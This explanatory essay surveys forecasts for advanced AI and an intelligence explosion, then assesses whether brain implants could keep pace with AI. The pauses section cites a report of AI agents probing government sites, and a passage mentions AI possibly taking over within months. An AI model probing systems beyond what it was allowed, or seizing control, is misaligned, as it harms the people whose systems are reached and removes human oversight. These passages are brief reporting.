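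The institute described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked panel members what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the closest match. The average expert expected 23% to pick the "rapid" one. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two differ because someone could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" while also being sure that those people will be wrong.

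*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts consider 80% likely. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until later.

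On Metaculus, a public prediction platform, anyone can enter a probability distribution over dates and change it as news arrives. The site combines these forecasts and later scores forecasters on what happened. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a combined forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

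Those dates are four years apart because their criteria differ. A weakly general system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. For the later date, a system must also pass a two-hour test by expert questioners and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A system that could do all the research at an AI company but couldn't build the car would not meet the criteria for the later date.

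Frequent scoring has not yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, though in principle it should. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree on how AI will score on tests next year and still disagree about whether high-scoring systems will soon be able to do whole jobs.

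### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates from a model. Since August 2026, it has preferred to date the Automated Coder using coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take 21 months, putting the Automated Coder in May 2028. But the current uplift is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers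 who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

The group's scenario *AI 2027* had superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

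The main reason for this change was METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

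They used several methods to work out what the new figure implied:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 gives February 2027.

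The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. If the true speed-up is 1.3 instead of 2, most of the dates move later together. The February date is especially unreliable because it comes from a small, unusual set of runs of a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of that error but reached no firm conclusion.

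Other people drew similar but weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027 within weeks. One redacted report on one company is weak evidence for a three-year change, even if the direction is right.

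### Why the dates are decades apart

The table gives the newest edition of each forecast. For comparison, it includes Scott Alexander's estimates from *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI beats people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
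| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | Same as above | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
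| Playtech, on Cybernews | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks | None | 2029–2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2034 |

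Most of these events are the arrival of some form of strong AI, so estimating a date for superintelligence requires adding the length of a takeoff to the forecast date.

Definitions explain a large part of the spread, including 56 years between the two AI Impacts dates and four between the two on Metaculus. Dates also depend on whether a forecast is about what AI could do or what it actually does. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them. The same view of the technology would therefore put the date when AI is actually doing half of those jobs around the mid-2040s.

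Some of the disagreement is real, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project both forecast AI that outperforms skilled professionals at cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's definition is stricter, requiring AI to beat top experts, yet its date is more than twenty years earlier. The condition about slowdowns can't explain this gap unless the institute's experts expect a slowdown lasting decades. They answered before METR's study came out, but they would have to revise their dates enormously to close the gap.

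### From 12 hours to 500

Extending METR's time horizons gives a rough forecast without a model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A research project that takes one person three months is about 500 working hours. To reach that length, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of about 42 (500/12), which is about 5.4 doublings.

The middle row of the table shows the result for three doubling times: METR's 89 days, the four months that later estimates suggest, and 207 days, close to the average pace since 2019. The other rows start from the ends of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

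| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | September 2027 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 12 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 |

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028, which is within this range.

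The calculation may be misleading, partly because it uses a 50% success rate. On the simplest version of METR's curve, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter as long. An AI that completed 500-hour projects 80% of the time would therefore need a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, which adds two doublings, or eight months at the middle rate.

The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical work inside AI companies. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to 240 hours on easily checked software tasks and perhaps four on typical company work. If horizons double every four months, AI would have reached 500 hours on easily checked software tasks in mid-2026, but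 would not reach 500 hours on typical company work until mid-2028.

Nobody knows what an AI with a 500-hour horizon could do, either. The AI Futures Project stopped using time horizons as its main method partly because it couldn't say what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters also disagreed about how much faster horizons should double as AI improves, which can change the forecast date by years. The extrapolation is most useful as a check on other forecasts. Someone who thinks no AI will be able to complete a three-month software project before 2040 has to explain why the trend will soon end.

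### What researchers think about an intelligence explosion

In AI Impacts' first survey, published in 2017, 29% of machine-learning researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely to be.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked for reasons instead of percentages. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Some had written about self-improving AI, some had taken part in related workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations.

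Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder. One PhD student pointed out that even experts struggle to recognize a groundbreaking idea in advance, so there is little for an AI to learn from.

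Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another fail within a couple of years. Academics said their field rewards criticism, and one said that a colleague who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. More sceptical participants added that companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. The divide doesn't show who is right, but it helps explain why Anthropic's staff and researchers who publish at conferences give such different dates.

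The interviews don't show that opinion has shifted since 2017, because the question was different. The sample was also neither random nor large, and people who think the subject is silly are less likely to spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the participants' positions for their charts, and one author did the rest of the coding.

Of the 20 people in the study who gave a clear view on what companies would do with AI that could do AI research, half expected them to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders might then not learn about a superhuman AI researcher until months after it existed. The later Metaculus question would also resolve late, since its resolution depends on when someone publicly announces the system.

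### Pauses and calls to slow down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but companies did so several times in 2026. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models again, with no fixed end date. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

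A short pause has little effect on these forecasts. If AI's abilities double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about a ninth of a doubling. The delay may be smaller, because researchers can keep working on algorithms while a training run waits. A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. An open-ended pause across the industry would matter much more, especially shortly before AI took over most AI research, because it would also postpone the resulting speed-up.

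Holding back a release is different from pausing training. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public saw less progress, but the company still had the model. Anyone extrapolating from public releases would have concluded that progress was slowing.

To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction about the real world, a forecaster must estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if the industry doesn't slow down and a 10% chance if it does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the event from likely to slightly unlikely, even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same.

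Support for slowing AI development has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Altman agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope people will prevent their forecast from coming true.

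If they succeed and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that would not prove their forecast wrong, but it would be hard to tell whether it was right. The best test would be the pace of research in the months before any pause. If METR went back to Anthropic in early 2027 and found that the speedup from AI was still 1.7 times or had fallen, that would be evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, whether or not anyone later slowed down.

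## Whether neural interfaces could keep pace with AI

If the earliest forecasts are right, AI will run its own research before anyone sells a brain implant to healthy people. A gradual merger of humans and AI depends on such devices to keep people involved as AI improves. So far, implants have helped a small number of people with paralysis to speak, type and move a cursor.

### How an implant reads the brain

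When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage around it, and a tiny electrode nearby can detect the change. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one of the most advanced systems. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 needle-like electrodes in the part of a man's brain that controls the muscles of speech. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells responsible for movement, and only people used to his speech could still understand him. The system turns his brain activity into text in four steps:

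1. Each electrode measures the voltage 30,000 times a second.
2. Software counts the moments when the voltage crosses a threshold well outside the background noise, and also measures the strength of the signal.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is trying to make each of 39 English speech sounds.
4. A language model combines these probabilities with the statistics of English to choose the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

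To train the network, researchers ask the man to try to say sentences shown on a screen, so they know what he meant. The network often confuses sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, such as "b" and "p", and the fourth step corrects many of these mistakes. If the network can't tell "bat" from "pat", the rest of a sentence about baseball will usually make clear which word he meant.

Decoding movement works similarly. The man imagines moving his hand, and another network uses the resulting brain activity to move a cursor. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a participant with paralysis steered a virtual quadcopter around an obstacle course by trying to move separate groups of fingers.

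These implants read instructions to muscles, not thoughts in general. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded from two brain areas in a woman with ALS. They identified with 94% accuracy which of 50 words she was trying to say, using signals from the area that controls speech movements. Their accuracy was below 12% when they used signals from part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long linked to producing speech. Reading someone's reasoning would require signals that researchers understand far less well than those for moving the lips.

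### Why writing to the brain is harder

A decoder can combine many weak signals, and a language model can correct its errors. Stimulation has neither advantage. Current from an electrode spreads to many neighboring neurons, which may have different functions. Willett and colleagues found that signals for the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue were mixed even at single electrodes. This helps with reading, because a small array can pick up all four, but stimulating the same spot might disturb all four at once.

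Training is also harder because, while researchers can record thousands of attempted sentences, they can only learn what a pattern of stimulation feels like by trying it and asking the person. According to *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces*, artificial sensations must be easy to tell apart and stable over time. Cochlear implants meet these requirements partly because the inner ear arranges pitches in order along its length. Nobody has a similar map for an idea such as "the second plan is better", and the pattern for that idea probably differs from person to person.

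Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes to restore sight by stimulating the brain. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists its device control and speech trials as active but its vision trial as upcoming. The only recipient of the vision implant it describes is a blind cat. Kurzweil's extra layers of neocortex would require writing far more complicated information to the brain than an image.

### The speed of speech and typing

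Before 2023, the record for any brain implant was 18 words a minute, set by a man who imagined writing by hand. That year, Willett and colleagues more than tripled it to 62, but their decoder got 23.8% of the words wrong. Another 2023 implant reached 78 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words.

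Accuracy has improved greatly since then. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier paper on the man in Card and colleagues' study, reports that more than eight months after surgery, accuracy was 97.5%. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people type on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements. The table compares the main results.

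| Study and task | Participants | Words per minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, attempted speech aloud | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Brown University, typing, faster participant | 1 of 2 | up to 22 | 1.6% |
| Card and colleagues, copying sentences aloud | 1 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, copying sentences silently | same man | 50 | 3.5% |
| Card and colleagues, everyday use | same man | 56 | no exact figure |

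Card and colleagues' abstract reports both 56 words a minute and accuracy above 99%, but the man didn't achieve them at the same time. He was most accurate when he repeated sentences aloud at 31 words a minute. In everyday use, he judged 53% of his sentences completely correct at once and corrected another 13% himself. He rated 26% mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong.

The implant has still changed his life. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, expressed almost two million words and kept a full-time job. He had managed six or seven words a minute with his previous methods. But people usually talk at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person who used this implant instead of talking would communicate about a third as fast.

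The other typist reached 47 characters a minute, or about nine words, according to Nature Asia (2026). Typing offers more privacy than speaking aloud.

More electrodes would probably improve accuracy. Willett and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplied the word error rate by 0.57. If that trend continued, four times as many electrodes would cut the error rate from 23.8% to about 7.7%. More electrodes wouldn't make the participant attempt words any faster, though. The best speeds have barely changed since 2023, although this partly reflects differences between a few very ill participants.

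Durability looks less worrying than it once did. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most arrays in 14 people could still decode intended movements, in some cases after 7.3 years. Convenience is a bigger problem. The man in Card and colleagues' study has wires running through his skull to a rack of computers, and his carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up the system.

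### Where the companies stand

Companies are trying to turn such systems into products. Neuralink's implant is wireless, and a robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had received the implant by late November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that regulators normally require before they consider approving a device for sale.

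Neuralink's performance figures come from the company itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects its announcements, reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. In 2024, some of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain tissue of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, which made it harder for him to control a cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing how it processed the signals. The company says it has seen no serious adverse effects from the device.

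Musk promised that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026). But the number of Neuralink participants rose only from 21 in January to a little over 30 in November.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh of electrodes through a vein to the brain's motor area. *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026) reports that ten volunteers used the first version to send messages, shop and bank online. The second version is wireless and has fewer electrodes. Synchron stopped recruiting for its trial in 2026 after disappointing results in the first patients. It blamed a connecting cable and said patients were not in danger, but must redesign the system before continuing.

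Precision Neuroscience places a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain, without piercing it. By October, doctors had used it in more than 110 procedures, according to Precision Neuroscience (2026). Neuralink's total is less than a third of that, but it consists of people who live with their implants. The FDA has cleared Precision's film only for stays of up to 30 days, and Precision Neuroscience (2025) acknowledged that the early ones lasted hours, during surgery.

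Another company, Paradromics, gave its first long-term implant to a woman in Michigan in June. Paradromics (2026) says she now uses it to speak through a synthesized voice, send texts and make phone calls. Fierce Biotech reports that China granted the world's first commercial approval for a brain-computer interface early in 2026, to a device that restores some hand movement after spinal injuries.

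Sam Altman's company, Merge Labs, is the furthest from a product. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company has raised $252 million to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. Merge Labs says it thinks about this effort "in decades rather than years".

### Is the connection the bottleneck?

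Musk's argument for faster implants is that people type at about ten bits a second while computers exchange a trillion. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. People can guess many letters in English from the letters before them, so each letter carries about one bit on average, and a five-letter word carries about five. Someone typing 120 words a minute therefore produces ten bits a second (120 × 5 / 60).

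The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister found that people process information at about the same rate, roughly 10 bits a second, across a wide range of tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they counted only information that changes the outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Our senses take in about a billion bits a second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), so behavior uses about one bit in every hundred million.

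The rate researchers often give for speech, 39 bits a second, measures the information in the sounds. Bergey and DeDeo estimated that the words carry about 13 bits a second, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). At five bits a word, a conversation at 160 words a minute also carries about 13 bits a second.

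Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that generates 500,000 tokens in eight hours, which is about 780 words a minute if a token is three-quarters of a word. Their estimate for all of OpenAI is 10 trillion tokens a day, or about 5.2 billion words a minute.

| Source | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant at its fastest | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant in everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
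| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| One AI agent | 780 | 65 |
| OpenAI's total output | 5.2 billion | 430 million |

A perfect speech implant would be well worth building because it would let a person with paralysis communicate at the speed of conversation, but it would do little to close the gap with AI. Even if an implant tripled a healthy person's output to 39 bits a second, a single AI agent would still produce more, and a company can run millions of agents.

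Information returning to the person has a similar limit. People read at 28 to 45 bits a second and understand less when they read faster. Nobody could read everything even one such agent writes, and sending the text straight into the brain wouldn't help unless the brain could understand it faster.

A faster connection between people and AI would save little time on long tasks. Suppose a manager speaks a 100-word instruction, an agent works for an hour, and the manager reads its 500-word report. At 160 words a minute for speech and 300 for reading, communication takes about two and a quarter minutes of a 62-minute cycle. An instant link would save less than 4% of the time, and an even smaller share as agents take on longer tasks. If the manager ran 30 agents at once, communication would fill the whole hour, but so would understanding 30 reports and deciding what to do about them.

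Musk's trillion bits also refer to raw data. A video call, for example, may transmit millions of bits a second, though the speaker's words carry only 13 bits a second.

The ten-bit estimate is contested, with good reason. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the measurements come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks. The limit might lie partly in our fingers and mouths, in which case an implant could let us communicate faster. In Neuralink's early cursor results, bypassing the hand has not yet produced a big increase in speed. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits a second, and Tesla Mag reports that several Neuralink participants have reached that range and one has passed 10. But these implants still read signals meant for the hand, so the results don't show how fast someone could communicate through a different part of the brain.

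Kurzweil could accept the ten-bit limit, because he wants the machine to become part of the thinking. The brain processes much more information internally than it outputs, and a device that took part in that processing might not be limited to what a person deliberately chooses to communicate. This would require implants that read and write far beyond the motor areas, which none of the companies has demonstrated in people.

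### Implants on the calendar

Even a device that worked perfectly would take years to reach healthy people. Precision Neuroscience says a man paralyzed from the neck down used an implant in 2006 to move a cursor, open email and play video games. Twenty years later, the implants from that line of research are still experimental. According to Precision Neuroscience, Nevro began in 2006 and won FDA approval in 2015 for a simpler device that stimulates the spinal cord to relieve pain. Paradromics plans to follow its first participant for six years.

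Regulators would also have to weigh the risks of brain surgery differently for healthy people. A person who can't speak may reasonably accept those risks to communicate at 56 words a minute, but a healthy person already speaks at about 160, so companies would have to prove some other large benefit.

UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink plans to implant healthy people by 2030. If it does, the implants might win approval in 2034 and be in wide use by 2039. On a slower schedule, a company might start work on a device for healthy people in 2035, take nine years to win approval, as Nevro did, and reach wide use ten years later, in 2054. The table compares both hypothetical schedules with takeoffs that start in January 2028.

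| Length of takeoff | End of takeoff | Faster schedule | Slower schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2029 | Trials in patients only | Trials in patients only |
| 5 years | January 2033 | Trials in healthy people | Nothing for healthy people |
| 20 years | January 2048 | In wide use since 2039 | On sale since 2044 but not in wide use |

In a takeoff of one year, implants would play almost no part. A takeoff of five years would probably end while healthy volunteers were still testing the first devices. Only the twenty-year takeoff leaves time for many people to get implants. But if a five-year takeoff began in 2038 instead of 2028, implants on the faster schedule would be in wide use for most of it.

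Surgery need not be the main delay. Epia Neuro, a start-up, says doctors can place its skull implant in less than an hour. A robot that did eight operations a day on 250 days a year would complete 2,000 annually, so giving implants to 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, within five years would take about 8,000 robots. Factories could build that many, but finding enough healthy people who want brain surgery might be harder.

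### Ways around the delay

A device that needs no surgery could spread much faster. Kandu's IpsiHand, a headset that helps people recover hand and arm movement after a stroke, has had FDA clearance since 2021. Kandu's *Randomized Controlled Trial Demonstrated Positive Outcomes for FDA-Cleared Brain-Computer Interface IpsiHand® System* (2026) reports that patients who used it at home improved by 6.0 points on a scale of arm function, compared with 1.5 for those who only exercised. But the headset is a therapy and doesn't provide a fast link to a computer.

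For communication, signals recorded from outside the skull are still weak and blurred. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that a headband that mostly detects facial muscle and eye activity performed better than some pure brainwave devices but worse than an ordinary mouse.

Ultrasound may offer a sharper picture. Besides Merge Labs, the start-up Bridge Neurotech is working on ultrasound, and it raised $13.5 million in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M*). But ultrasound usually tracks changes in blood flow, which happen seconds after neurons fire. It might therefore reveal what someone intends to do, but it might never be a quick way to type.

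AI could also speed up neuroscience. It already decodes the neural signals, and when Card and colleagues switched to a newer kind of neural network, the median time to finalize a sentence fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.8. OpenAI is helping Merge Labs build AI models for its research. During a takeoff, AI might design better electrodes in days and discover how to write information to the brain that nobody can write now.

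Testing would still take time. If Nevro's nine years had consisted of three years of design and six of trials and review, instant design would have saved only three. AI might predict some harms from simulations, and governments could let volunteers accept more risk in an emergency. But a reaction between an electrode and living tissue can take years to appear, and researchers would have to check a simulation against data from real patients before relying on it.

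The remaining option is to use existing devices, such as phones (Altman's example) or workstations (Vinge's). Ordinary speech is almost three times as fast as the best speech implant in everyday use, and people already read almost as fast as they can understand. Screens and microphones don't need clinical trials, billions of people own them, and a company can give all of those people access to a better model on the day it's released.

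This is the only kind of integration that could keep up with a one-year takeoff, at least in the sense that people would still have access to the newest AI. They could use it to summarize long reports, check the work of other AI systems and explain unfamiliar ideas. But their own thinking would stay at roughly the same speed, so they would have to leave more of the work to AI every time it improved.
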